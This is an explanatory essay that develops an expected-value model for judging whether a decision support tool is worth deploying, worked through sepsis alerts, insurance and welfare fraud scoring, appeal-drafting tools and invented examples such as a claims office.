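# An expected-value model for judging whether a decision support tool is worth deploying

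## The deployment question and the terms needed to answer it

A decision support tool is a system that advises a person on a decision or makes some of the decisions itself. Hospitals use such tools to warn of dangerous infections, insurers to identify doubtful claims, and public agencies to draft rulings on benefits. Some are simple scoring formulas, but most newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past cases. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, points out that such a system needs substantial, continuing resources, which only an expectation of clear benefit can justify. Evidence on whether the benefits justify the resources is scarce. Meyer cites a review that found 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals, published between 2010 and 2021, of which nine dealt with the cost of putting a system in place.

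An organisation that is considering a tool has to compare working with it to a baseline, which is what people would do without it. The tool is worth deploying if it raises the value of people's decisions above that baseline by more than the total cost of its errors, people's time and running it.

### Three tools at work

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital software company Epic Systems, gives each emergency department or ward patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, staff get an alert and have to decide whether the patient needs another look, more tests or treatment. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

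*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that insurers commonly send the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud to an investigator and never investigate those with the lowest. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a similar scoring system that the city built for welfare applications. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant at home. A high score here is only advice to look closer, but a low score is close to a final decision because no investigator will see the case.

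Nevada's employment agency has bought a tool that drafts complete rulings on unemployment appeals. It uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write documents. The tool reviews the record of an appeal, checks the relevant law and writes a recommended decision, which needs the approval of the referee who heard the appeal. Unlike the nurse with a sepsis alert, who gets a warning, the referee starts with a draft decision.

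### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is usually the first thing people ask about these tools, but it can be a poor guide to how useful they are. Gupta, Chintalapati and colleagues (2026), in *An innovative method to increase the efficiency of AI-based fraud detection model*, trained several standard models on 15,420 car insurance claims, 6% of them fraudulent. One model was right on 93.75% of the test claims but caught only 2.4% of the frauds. A rule that called every claim honest would have been right about 94% of the time and caught no frauds.

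A tool that looks for something rare can be right almost every time and still be nearly useless. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) classify 32 performance measures and conclude that purely statistical ones, including accuracy, cannot show whether anyone should use a model in practice. A measure that can show this has to account for the consequences of errors.

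Nevada's contract for an unemployment appeals tool requires it to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. That figure doesn't show whether the errors deny benefits to people who are owed them or grant benefits to people who are not. It also doesn't show how often referees are right on their own. A tool that is right 90% of the time may help referees who are right 80% of the time, but it may make referees who are right 95% of the time less accurate.

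Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a technology award, says the tool cuts turnaround time by up to 75%, though The Nevada Independent later found the agency still testing it on old appeals. Officials estimate that a draft takes five minutes and human review another 10 to 30, while the old process took anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. By these estimates, long appeals should go much faster, but an appeal that used to take ten minutes would take at least fifteen.

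Amsterdam did compare its system with its baseline. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of them ending in rejection. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the number of investigations rose instead, and the chance that an investigation would find a real problem was almost the same as when caseworkers worked by hand. The city shelved the system that November.

A comparison can also favour the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians with and without advice from a language model across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Those with the advice made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results are much closer to what a clinic needs to know than an accuracy score is, but they don't weight errors by severity, so a misread rash counts as much as a missed case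 of meningitis.

### Expected value

Expected value is the standard way to weigh the possible results of a choice. It is the average of those results, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a factory runs 1,000 identical pumps. Each year one pump in 20 fails, at a cost of $1,000. A yearly inspection costs $30 and always prevents the failure. The expected cost of skipping the inspection is

0.05 × $1,000 + 0.95 × $0 = $50 per pump.

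Inspecting a pump costs $30 and avoids an average loss of $50, so it is worth $20 per pump, or $20,000 a year for the whole factory. Most uninspected pumps cost nothing and a few cost $1,000, but the average is what matters to someone who makes the same choice many times.

If only one pump in 50 fails, skipping inspections costs the factory an average of $20 a pump. Doing the inspections leaves it $10 a pump worse off than if it skipped them, even though they work exactly as well as before.

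### The two-by-two table

Calculating a tool's expected value requires a list of the possible results. A yes-or-no decision has four, because the case either has the condition or does not, and the decision-maker either acts or does not. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) argue in *Better Decisions through Science* that such decisions have essentially the same structure in every field, whether they concern a tumour on an x-ray, a prisoner up for parole or a crack in an aircraft wing.

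Van Calster and colleagues provide real counts from their test of ADNEX on 894 women. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Acting here means choosing advanced surgery over a conservative operation, and the model recommends it when the estimated probability is 10% or more.

| | Tumour is malignant | Tumour is benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** (advanced surgery) | True positive: 414 | False positive: 164 |
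| **Do not act** (conservative surgery) | False negative: 20 | True negative: 296 |

A false positive means acting on a case that does not have the condition, and a false negative, or miss, means failing to act on a case that does. The two errors harm different people in different ways, and seldom to the same degree.

Three rates summarise the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that have the condition: 434 of 894, or 49%.
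- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with the condition that the decision catches: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of cases without the condition that the decision wrongly flags: 164 of 460, or 36%.

Anyone who knows these rates and the total number of cases can rebuild all four cells.

Sensitivity means little without the false positive rate, because changing the threshold changes both. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease, that measures fluid pressure in the eye. In their hypothetical population, a threshold of 20 catches 90% of the people with glaucoma but wrongly flags half of the healthy people. Raising the threshold to 35 avoids nearly all of these false positives but misses more than half of the people with glaucoma. A vendor can therefore reach almost any sensitivity by lowering the threshold far enough.

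The base rate strongly affects how likely a flag is to be right, but it is a property of the population, so a buyer cannot learn it from the tool. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the Epic model through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model wrongly flagged 12% of the visits without sepsis at Oregon Health & Science University, and only 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yet 26% of the flags in Oregon were right, compared with 20% in Cleveland, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon visits.

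For the same reason, test results from an artificial mix of cases need to be adjusted to the real mix. Gupta and colleagues also ran their models on data to which they had added synthetic frauds until fraudulent and honest claims were about equal in number. On that data, one model caught 99.9% of frauds and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest claims, and 98% of its flags were right. If the first two rates held in the original mix, with 6% fraud, about 77% of its flags would be right.

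One practical difficulty in filling in the table is deciding what counts as a case, meaning one occasion for a decision. The Epic model produces dozens of scores for a single patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, counting each hospital stay once. When each score was counted separately, about 4% of alerts were correct, or about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that wants to know how often false alerts will interrupt staff needs to count alerts, because the per-stay figure would understate how often this happens.

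Another difficulty is that nobody may know the truth about uninvestigated cases. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) describes an insurance claims process, under Norwegian law, in which 99.9% of claims go through without investigation and count as legitimate, so any fraud among them is recorded as an honest claim. Such records understate the base rate and overstate sensitivity.

### An invented example: the claims office

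In this invented example, an office handles 10,000 insurance claims a year, of which 5% are fraudulent. Staff hold flagged claims and pay the rest. A missed fraud costs the office $2,000, and an honest claim wrongly held costs $100. These amounts are the error costs, meaning how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one on the same claim. Reviewers' time costs $1 a minute.

At present a reviewer looks at every claim unaided, and this is the baseline. The office could give the reviewer a fraud-detection tool or let the tool decide by itself. Either option would add fixed costs of $80,000 a year for building, integration, training and monitoring, regardless of the number of claims.

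| Input | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Reviewer's time per claim | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | none |
| Tool's fee per claim | none | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The last two rows make up the decision cost, which is what it takes to reach one decision.

With a base rate of 5%, the office should expect 500 frauds and 9,500 honest claims in a year. A reviewer alone catches 70% of the 500 frauds, which is 350, and misses 150. The same reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 honest claims, which is 475, and lets the other 9,025 through. The same steps give the other two columns.

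| Expected outcome per 10,000 claims | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught (true positives) | 350 | 425 | 400 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 150 | 75 | 100 |
| Honest claims held (false positives) | 475 | 760 | 950 |
| Honest claims paid (true negatives) | 9,025 | 8,740 | 8,550 |

These are averages, like the $50 pump, and a real year would scatter around them.

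Ranking the arrangements by accuracy gives an odd order. Paying every claim unread would be right on 95% of claims, compared with 93.75% for the reviewer alone, 91.65% for the reviewer with the tool and 89.5% for the tool alone. The reviewer alone catches 70% of frauds, but happens to have the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as the model in Gupta and colleagues' test that caught 2.4%.

With the tool, the reviewer catches 75 more frauds a year and spends 80,000 minutes reviewing instead of 100,000, but also holds 285 more honest claims, nearly four for each extra fraud caught. The tool alone catches 50 more frauds than the unaided reviewer and needs no reviewing time, but it holds twice as many honest claims. Neither change is better on every measure, so the office cannot choose between them until it combines the errors, reviewing time and fees in one equation.

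## One equation for correct decisions, errors and the cost of deciding

The easiest way to build such an equation is to start from a very small model and add to it. Mateos-Garcia (2017), in *To Err is Algorithm*, treats the use of algorithms as a trade-off between more good decisions and more costly errors. His essay for general readers, Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), values a decision by its accuracy *a*, the reward *r* for being right and the penalty *p* for being wrong. The expected value of the decision is

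E = ar − (1 − a)p.

The decision is worth making if E is above zero, which means that ar is larger than (1 − a)p. Dividing both sides by (1 − a) and by r gives

a / (1 − a) > p / r.

The left side is the odds of being right. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so it is worth using if an error costs less than four times what a right decision earns.

The essay contrasts a system that recommends television programmes with one that runs a nuclear power station. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a good recommendation earns a streaming service 10 cents and a bad one costs it 2 cents by annoying viewers. The penalty is a fifth of the reward, so recommendations make money on average at any accuracy above about 17%. A recommender that is right only 40% of the time earns an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 cents per suggestion.

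Suppose a right decision at the power station is worth $1,000 and a wrong one does $10 million of damage. The odds of being right must then exceed 10,000 to 1 for a control system to be worth using. A system that is right 99.9% of the time has odds of 999 to 1 and loses an average of $9,001 per decision, so nobody should use it, even though it is far more accurate than the recommender.

Companies sometimes act on this condition without writing it down. In 2017 YouTube stopped placing adverts in videos with fewer than 10,000 views. Robohub uses the model to explain that a small audience made the reward for a good match low, while placing an advert next to an offensive video could be expensive.

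### Four outcomes in place of two

A single accuracy and a single penalty can't separate false positives from false negatives, a limitation that the essay itself lists. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives an example with all four outcomes, in which a bank approves or refuses a credit card purchase:

| | Purchase is fraudulent | Purchase is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
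| **Refuse** | Bank gains $20 | Bank loses $20 |
| **Approve** | Bank loses the full amount | Bank gains 2% of the amount |

Refusing a fraudulent purchase has some value because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one has a cost because it annoys the customer. On a $1,000 purchase, approving a fraud (a miss) leaves the bank $1,020 worse off than refusing it, and refusing an honest purchase (a false positive) leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving it. The first error cost is about 25 times the second. On a $50 purchase, the error costs are $70 and $21, a ratio of just over three, so no single penalty can represent the error costs of both purchases.

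If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, a case ends as a true positive with probability *bs* and as a false negative with probability *b*(1 − *s*). It ends as a false positive with probability (1 − *b*)*f* and as a true negative with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). The expected value of the outcomes is the sum of their four values, each multiplied by its probability.

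### What it takes to reach the decision

The decision cost is the same whether the decision turns out right or wrong. Its largest part is often the cost of people's time, which is the minutes spent per case multiplied by the cost of a minute. The decision cost also includes the tool's fee per use.

Delay should have its own term, separate from working time. An appeal that takes a referee ten minutes to decide may first wait three weeks in a queue, and that delay mostly harms the person waiting for benefits. A tool can shorten the work without shortening the queue, or the reverse.

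Fixed costs belong in the yearly total, with one-off costs spread over the years of use. For example, a tool that costs $90,000 to build and lasts three years adds $30,000 to each year's fixed cost.

The whole equation, for any one way of deciding, is

value per case = bs·TP + b(1 − s)·FN + (1 − b)f·FP + (1 − b)(1 − f)·TN − D

D = wt + k + cd

value per year = N × value per case − F.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
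|---|---|---|
| b | Base rate | share of cases |
| s | Sensitivity | share of cases with the condition |
| f | False positive rate | share of cases without the condition |
| TP, FN, FP, TN | Value of a true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative | $ per case |
| D | Decision cost | $ per case |
| w, t | Cost of a person's minute, and minutes needed | $ per minute, minutes per case |
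| k | Tool's fee | $ per case |
| c, d | Cost of a day's delay, and days of delay | $ per day, days per case |
| N | Number of cases | cases per year |
| F | Fixed cost | $ per year |

Dollars are a convenient unit for the equation. Elkan notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness, but all the terms must be in the same unit before they can be added.

### Comparing two ways of deciding the same cases

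Few hospitals could put a price on correctly leaving a healthy patient alone. Fortunately, they don't need to if they only want to know whether a tool improves on the baseline. That comparison depends only on the error costs and the decision costs. Let *M* be the error cost of a miss, TP − FN, and *H* the error cost of a false positive, TN − FP. Substituting these into the equation gives

value per case = [b·TP + (1 − b)·TN] − [b(1 − s)M + (1 − b)f·H + D].

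The first bracket is what the cases would be worth if every decision were right and cost nothing to reach. It depends only on the cases, so it is the same with the tool as without it, and it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. The second bracket is the cost per case of errors and of deciding. The net value per case is therefore the baseline's cost minus the tool's cost. Writing 1 for the tool and 0 for the baseline,

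net value per case = b(s₁ − s₀)M − (1 − b)(f₁ − f₀)H − (D₁ − D₀)

net value per year = N × net value per case − F.

The net value per case is the gain from catching more cases, minus the loss from more false positives, minus any rise in the decision cost. Here F is the fixed cost that the tool adds to the baseline.

The cancellation works only if the cases are the same, as an example from Elkan shows. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that this is incoherent as an account of the bank's money, because refusing an applicant leaves the bank's assets unchanged, a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan loses 5. Suppose the bank sees two good and two bad applicants and gets one of each kind wrong. It loses 4. If it instead made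 four good loans, it would gain 4, a difference of 8. Under the table's costs, the difference is only 6.

The missing 2 comes from the applicants. The group of four good borrowers contains two more people who would repay, and each is worth 1 to the bank however well it makes its decisions. The table works well for comparing two ways of judging the same people. If the bank approved everyone in the mixed group, it would lose 8 instead of 4, and its cost in the table would rise from 6 to 10, which is the same difference of 4.

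This matters when comparing a year with the tool to the year before it. The second year's cases are different, and the tool itself may have changed which cases arrive, for instance if fraudsters hear about it and stop applying. Error costs alone don't include the value of preventing a fraud attempt.

### Decisions that nobody would otherwise make

The value of a right decision does matter when a tool takes on cases that would otherwise go undecided. Robohub describes an online video company that uses an algorithm to match adverts to millions of videos, far too many for people to handle. Without the algorithm, the company would make no matches at all.

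Suppose, with invented figures, that a good match earns 5 cents, a bad one costs 20 cents and the algorithm is right 90% of the time. Its expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 cents per video, or $25,000 for a million videos before running costs. A person who spent 30 seconds on each video at $1 a minute would cost 50 cents per video, ten times what a good match earns.

If the company counted only the errors, it would wrongly conclude that it should leave the videos alone. An error leaves it 25 cents worse off than a good match, and one match in ten is an error, so the algorithm would seem to cost 2.5 cents per video, while leaving the videos alone would seem to cost nothing. This calculation omits the 5 cents that each video could earn. Many tools improve some decisions and make others possible, and these two groups of cases need separate calculations.

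### The claims office

At the claims office every claim gets a decision with or without the tool, so error costs are enough. The office's inputs put no price on delay. For the reviewer working alone, the cost per claim of missed frauds, honest claims held and reviewing time is

0.05 × 0.30 × $2,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $100 + 10 × $1 = $30.00 + $4.75 + $10.00 = $44.75.

The same calculation for all three arrangements gives:

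| Cost per claim | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | $30.00 | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Honest claims held | $4.75 | $7.60 | $9.50 |
| Reviewer's time | $10.00 | $8.00 | $0.00 |
| Tool's fee | $0.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| **Total** | **$44.75** | **$31.10** | **$30.00** |

Giving the reviewer the tool lowers the cost per claim from $44.75 to $31.10, a net value of $13.65. At 10,000 claims a year, that comes to $136,500. Subtracting the $80,000 of fixed costs leaves $56,500.

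Most of the benefit comes from catching more frauds, which saves $15.00 per claim. The reviewer's shorter working time saves another $2.00. But the office loses $2.85 by holding more honest claims and pays the $0.50 fee. If the tool had saved the same two minutes and left the error rates unchanged, it would have been worth $1.50 per claim, or $15,000 a year, and the office would have lost $65,000 on it.

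The tool alone is cheaper still, by $1.10 per claim, because it saves more in reviewing time than its extra errors cost. The difference is small on these inputs, and a change in the cost of labour or fraud could easily reverse the order, since the tool alone saves mostly on labour and the other arrangement mostly on fraud.

### How many cases a tool needs

Fixed costs make the verdict depend on volume. The break-even volume is the number of cases at which the yearly gain just covers them:

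break-even volume = F / net value per case.

For the reviewer with the tool, the break-even volume is $80,000 / $13.65, or about 5,860 claims a year. With the same tool, an office with 5,000 claims would lose $11,750 a year, while one with 10,000 would gain $56,500 and one with 20,000 would gain $193,000. If the net value per case is zero or negative, there is no break-even volume, because additional cases leave the loss unchanged or increase it.

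The formula assumes that the net value per case stays the same as the number of cases grows. Mateos-Garcia expects it to fall. People have more reason to game an algorithm once it becomes popular, its accuracy improves more slowly with scale, and supervision gets more expensive. (His model includes a supervisor, who is worth paying if correcting the algorithm's errors gains more than the checking costs.)

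Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, gives an invented case in which the fall is steep. One in every 100 actions a system attempts is unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. Staff can review 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they review. In a pilot with 300 actions a day, they can review every action, and the expected loss is $32,850 a year, or 30 cents per action. At the planned volume of 1,644 actions a day, the same staff can review just over a third, and the expected loss rises to $827,820 a year, or $1.38 per action. Applying the pilot's loss per action to the planned volume would have understated the loss by more than three quarters.

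An organisation extrapolating from a pilot should therefore check which inputs depend on volume. As volume grows, a bulk discount may lower the software fee, but reviewers' attention usually gets scarcer.

### Pricing every error the same

Several other methods also reduce a tool's performance to one number. The closest to the equation here is by Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, who use it to choose among language models. Their expected cost per query is

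fee + price of latency × waiting time + price of error × error rate + price of abstention × abstention rate.

Latency is the time the model takes to respond. An abstention is a query the system does not answer, for example because it passes the query to a person. Each price is what the user would pay to avoid one more second of latency, one more error or one more abstention. Finding the price of an error is a substantial problem.

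In an invented example, one model costs $0.001 per question and is wrong 30% of the time, while another costs $0.05 and is wrong 5% of the time. For each question, the second model costs 4.9 cents more and makes 0.25 fewer errors on average, so the method ranks it higher if an error costs more than 4.9 / 0.25, or about 20 cents.

Zellinger and Thomson ran such a comparison at June 2025 prices on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. They tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3), which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, against GPT-4.1 and two versions of Meta's Llama. On 500 of the hardest questions, the reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

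When waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives $0.01). The threshold was about $10 when waiting cost up to $5 a minute, and about $100 when it cost $10 a minute. Even $0.20 is very little for an error at work, since repeating a five-minute task costs more than that at any wage above about $2 an hour.

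They also tested cascades, in which a cheaper model answers first and passes the questions it is unsure about to a more expensive one. When waiting was free, sending every question to Qwen3 was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone at most of the error costs they tried, up to $10,000 per error. Llama 3.1 405B was poor at answering the questions but unusually good at detecting its own errors. It also graded the answers in the experiment, with access to the correct solutions, which may have made it look slightly better than it was.

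Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should typically buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost much more than computing. Newer models have replaced all six models tested, so the dollar thresholds reflect mid-2025, but the reasoning still holds wherever the better model's extra fee is small compared with the cost of the errors it avoids. The experiments don't show that any of the models is worth deploying, because they compare the models only with each other and leave out fixed costs.

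*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how serious an error must be to change the verdict on a tool, instead of assuming a value for errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall as long as a defect takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo keeps minutes and dollars in separate columns because the conversion between them depends on the workplace. Readers who know how long a defect takes to deal with in their own office can apply the result directly.

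Giving every error the same price leads to the wrong decision at the claims office. Working alone, the reviewer makes 625 errors per 10,000 claims. With the tool, the reviewer makes 835, which is 0.021 more per claim, but saves two minutes per claim. By Lijo's formula, the tool is worth using only if an error is less harmful than losing 2 / 0.021, or about 95, minutes. At $1 a minute, that is $95. Both kinds of error cost the office more than $95, so the tool appears not to be worth buying, although it is worth $13.65 per claim. The formula doesn't distinguish the 285 errors the tool adds, which cost $100 each, from the 75 it removes, which cost $2,000 each. The general version of Zellinger and Thomson's equation could handle this because it allows a separate price for each kind of event, but their experiments use one price for all errors.

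### The cost of a correct answer

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that charges 2 cents per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 4 cents, because it needs two attempts on average per correct answer. The measure is easy to compare with the cost of hiring an expert, who they assume is nearly always right. It is also good for tracking prices. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer on a set of 500 MATH problems halved about every 2.6 months.

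Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at one problem are not independent, since a model that fails once may keep failing. Erol and colleagues largely avoid this objection by estimating the success rate separately for each problem, and they assign an infinite cost to any problem that a model never solves.

A more serious difficulty for deployment is that the division leaves out any cost of a wrong answer beyond the price of the attempt. That makes sense if someone can recognise a wrong answer immediately, throw it away and try again. A claims office can't, because it finds out only later, if ever, that it has paid a fraudulent claim.

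Erol and colleagues demonstrate the weakness themselves by telling a small, cheap model to pick answers at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was $0.00021. The best result from a model that tried to answer the questions, with a human expert available as the alternative on each one, was $8.07. The random guesser looked nearly 40,000 times cheaper, even though random guessing among four options is wrong three times out of four.

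At the claims office, the cost-of-pass would be $10.67 for the reviewer alone, $9.27 for the reviewer with the tool and $0.56 for the tool alone. Paying every claim unread would have the lowest cost-of-pass, zero, because deciding would cost nothing, but missed frauds would cost the office an average of $100 per claim. Erol and colleagues suggest adding the cost of checking and a penalty for failed attempts, and note that fields such as healthcare and finance need different values for different errors, but their main results include none of these.

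### Adding points together

Some organisations choose tools by scoring them. Right Decisions' *Use the DSS Clinical Objective Value Score*, guidance from the Scottish health service's decision support programme, recommends a formula credited to Osheroff (2012):

Score = P + O + C + N + G − (D + C).

P is the impact on patients, O is the impact on the organisation, and the first C is the impact on clinicians. N is the number of patients who benefit, and G is the gap between current and ideal practice. D is the difficulty of the project, and the second C is its cost.

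The formula adds N, the number of patients, whereas the equation for net value multiplies by it. If staff rate each term from 0 to 5, raising N from 2 to 4 adds two points whether the tool prevents deaths or spares patients a second phone call. When the benefit per patient is multiplied by the number of patients, doubling that number adds far more value for the tool that prevents deaths. Adding G, the gap between current and ideal practice, causes the same problem. If doctors already treat a condition as well as anyone could, a tool has nothing to improve, yet a G of zero only removes that term's points.

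Careful rating could fix part of this. If each extra point meant ten times as many patients, or ten times the benefit to each, adding the two ratings would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. But then the rest of the formula would be wrong, because the organisation's actual savings should be added to the benefit for patients, and the actual costs subtracted from it. Right Decisions offers the score as a reference point for planning and asks users to consider how certain each rating is. The score may be good enough for sorting a long list of early ideas, but it can't show whether a tool will repay its cost.

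Scores also depend on how people assign them. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten platforms for building AI agents. A panel watched demonstrations, rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities and added the ratings. For eight of the nine capabilities, the platforms' ranking correlated at 0.93 or higher with their ranking by total score, although the capabilities included ones as different as memory and support for technical standards. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raises every rating. The winning platform scored 69.2 and those in third place scored 63.0, but the bank had no way to convert the 6.2-point difference into money and compare it with a difference in licence fees.

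## The baseline: what would be decided without the tool

A tool's net value is measured against what would happen without it, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the tool. If a tool halves an office's errors but a one-page checklist would have done the same, the office has paid for the tool without gaining anything over the checklist.

The best baseline is the best option the organisation could actually use instead of the tool. This may be current practice. It may be a policy of acting on every case or on none, which doesn't require anyone to look at individual cases. It may also be a simpler or cheaper tool or, if the tool advises a person, the same tool deciding alone. A tool can improve on current practice and still be worse than one of these alternatives, so comparing it with current practice alone doesn't show whether it is the best choice.

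### How good unaided people are

Gooen (2021), in *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?*, argues that the alternative to an automated decision is often a mediocre one that took somebody a lot of time and worry. Software then doesn't have to be very accurate to be preferable. The essay is a quick sketch without measurements, but many studies compare formulas with experts. The blog Conversable Economist quotes a 2024 review by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reports that in the median study formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%.

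That is one fewer error in every 20 cases. If all errors cost the same, switching to the formula is worth 5% of the cost of an error in each case, plus the value of any clinician time it saves. If an error costs $100, the gain in accuracy is worth $5 per case.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Sunstein cites work on bail decisions in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, while the best 10% outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information about the defendant that the algorithm lacked. A court that replaced all its judges' decisions with the algorithm's would get worse decisions in its best judges' cases. An organisation therefore needs its own staff's error rates, because the average for their profession may be a poor guide.

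Sometimes neither people nor algorithms can predict an outcome well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used years of data on thousands of children to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children turned 15. For single events, such as whether the main caregiver had been laid off, the predictions were only slightly better than random. An agency whose decisions depend on such events may do about as well by treating every family alike, with no software to pay for.

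### Choosing between a person and a machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) provides a criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should watch for equipment failures. The criterion requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for each of them, the prior probability of a failure (the base rate), the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones.

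The criterion follows from the net value per case in the previous section, without the decision cost. Write 0 for the person, 1 for the automation and *m* for the miss rate, which is 1 − *s*. The automation is better if it saves more on misses than it loses on false alarms:

bM(m₀ − m₁) > (1 − b)H(f₁ − f₀).

If the automation does raise more false alarms, dividing both sides by bM(f₁ − f₀) gives

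(m₀ − m₁) / (f₁ − f₀) > (1 − b)H / (bM).

The left side now depends only on how well the person and the automation perform, and the right side depends only on the situation in which they work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal checks, while a sensor misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 4%. The left side is 0.15 / 0.03 = 5. In a plant where one check in 100 involves a failure, the sensor is better if a miss costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. In a plant where only one check in 1,000 does, a miss has to cost more than about 200 times as much as a false alarm. The better choice can therefore depend on how common failures are, even when the error rates stay the same.

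The inequality becomes simpler in some limiting cases:

| Limiting case | Better choice |
|---|---|
| One of the two has fewer misses and fewer false alarms | That one, whatever the base rate and costs |
| Failures become extremely rare while the error costs stay fixed | The one with fewer false alarms |
| A miss becomes extremely expensive compared with a false alarm | The one with fewer misses |
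| Both errors cost the same | The more accurate one |
| bM = (1 − b)H | The one with the lower sum of miss rate and false alarm rate |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares decisions made by judges alone, by an algorithm alone, and by judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation. In the court studied, in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, is a formula that uses age and criminal history. In a randomised trial of some 1,900 cases, the judge saw its recommendation in about half. Judges demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation. Following the formula in every case would have meant demanding it in about 36%.

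Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it, so the trial can't measure the judges' full error rate, but it can measure how much the advice changed that rate. The trial assigned advice to cases at random, so the share of people who would have caused no trouble is the same on average in both groups. This unknown share cancels when Ben-Michael and colleagues subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

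The advice did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The formula alone did significantly worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, it produced more false positives, which are cases where someone who would have caused no trouble is given cash bail. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges, although much more capable models have appeared since.

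A county that looked only at the formula's accuracy could have missed both results. But these error rates count a false positive and a miss equally. A county that considered a missed violent crime far worse than an unnecessary demand for bail might rank the formula differently.

### Advice that changes no decision

Advice can be accurate and still worthless, if the person would have done the same thing without it. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) turns this into a calculation:

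value of information = expected value of the best decision with the information − expected value of the best decision without it.

In Howard's example, a construction company bidding for a contract wants to know how much to pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer depends on what the company would do with the figure. If it would submit the same bid whatever the spy reported, it should pay nothing.

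The factory from the first section inspects every pump, at $30 each, to avoid failures that cost $1,000. Suppose a sensor correctly sorts the pumps into a riskier sixth, of which 10% will fail, and a safer five sixths, of which 4% will fail. A pump in the safer group still has an expected loss of $40, more than the price of an inspection, so the factory goes on inspecting every pump and the sensor is worth nothing.

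Suppose a different sensor sorts the pumps into two halves, one with an 8% risk and the other with a 2% risk. The expected loss in the safer half is $20 per pump, so the factory can stop inspecting those pumps and save $10 on each. The saving averages $5 per pump over all 1,000 pumps, or $5,000 a year, and the factory should pay no more than that for the sensor.

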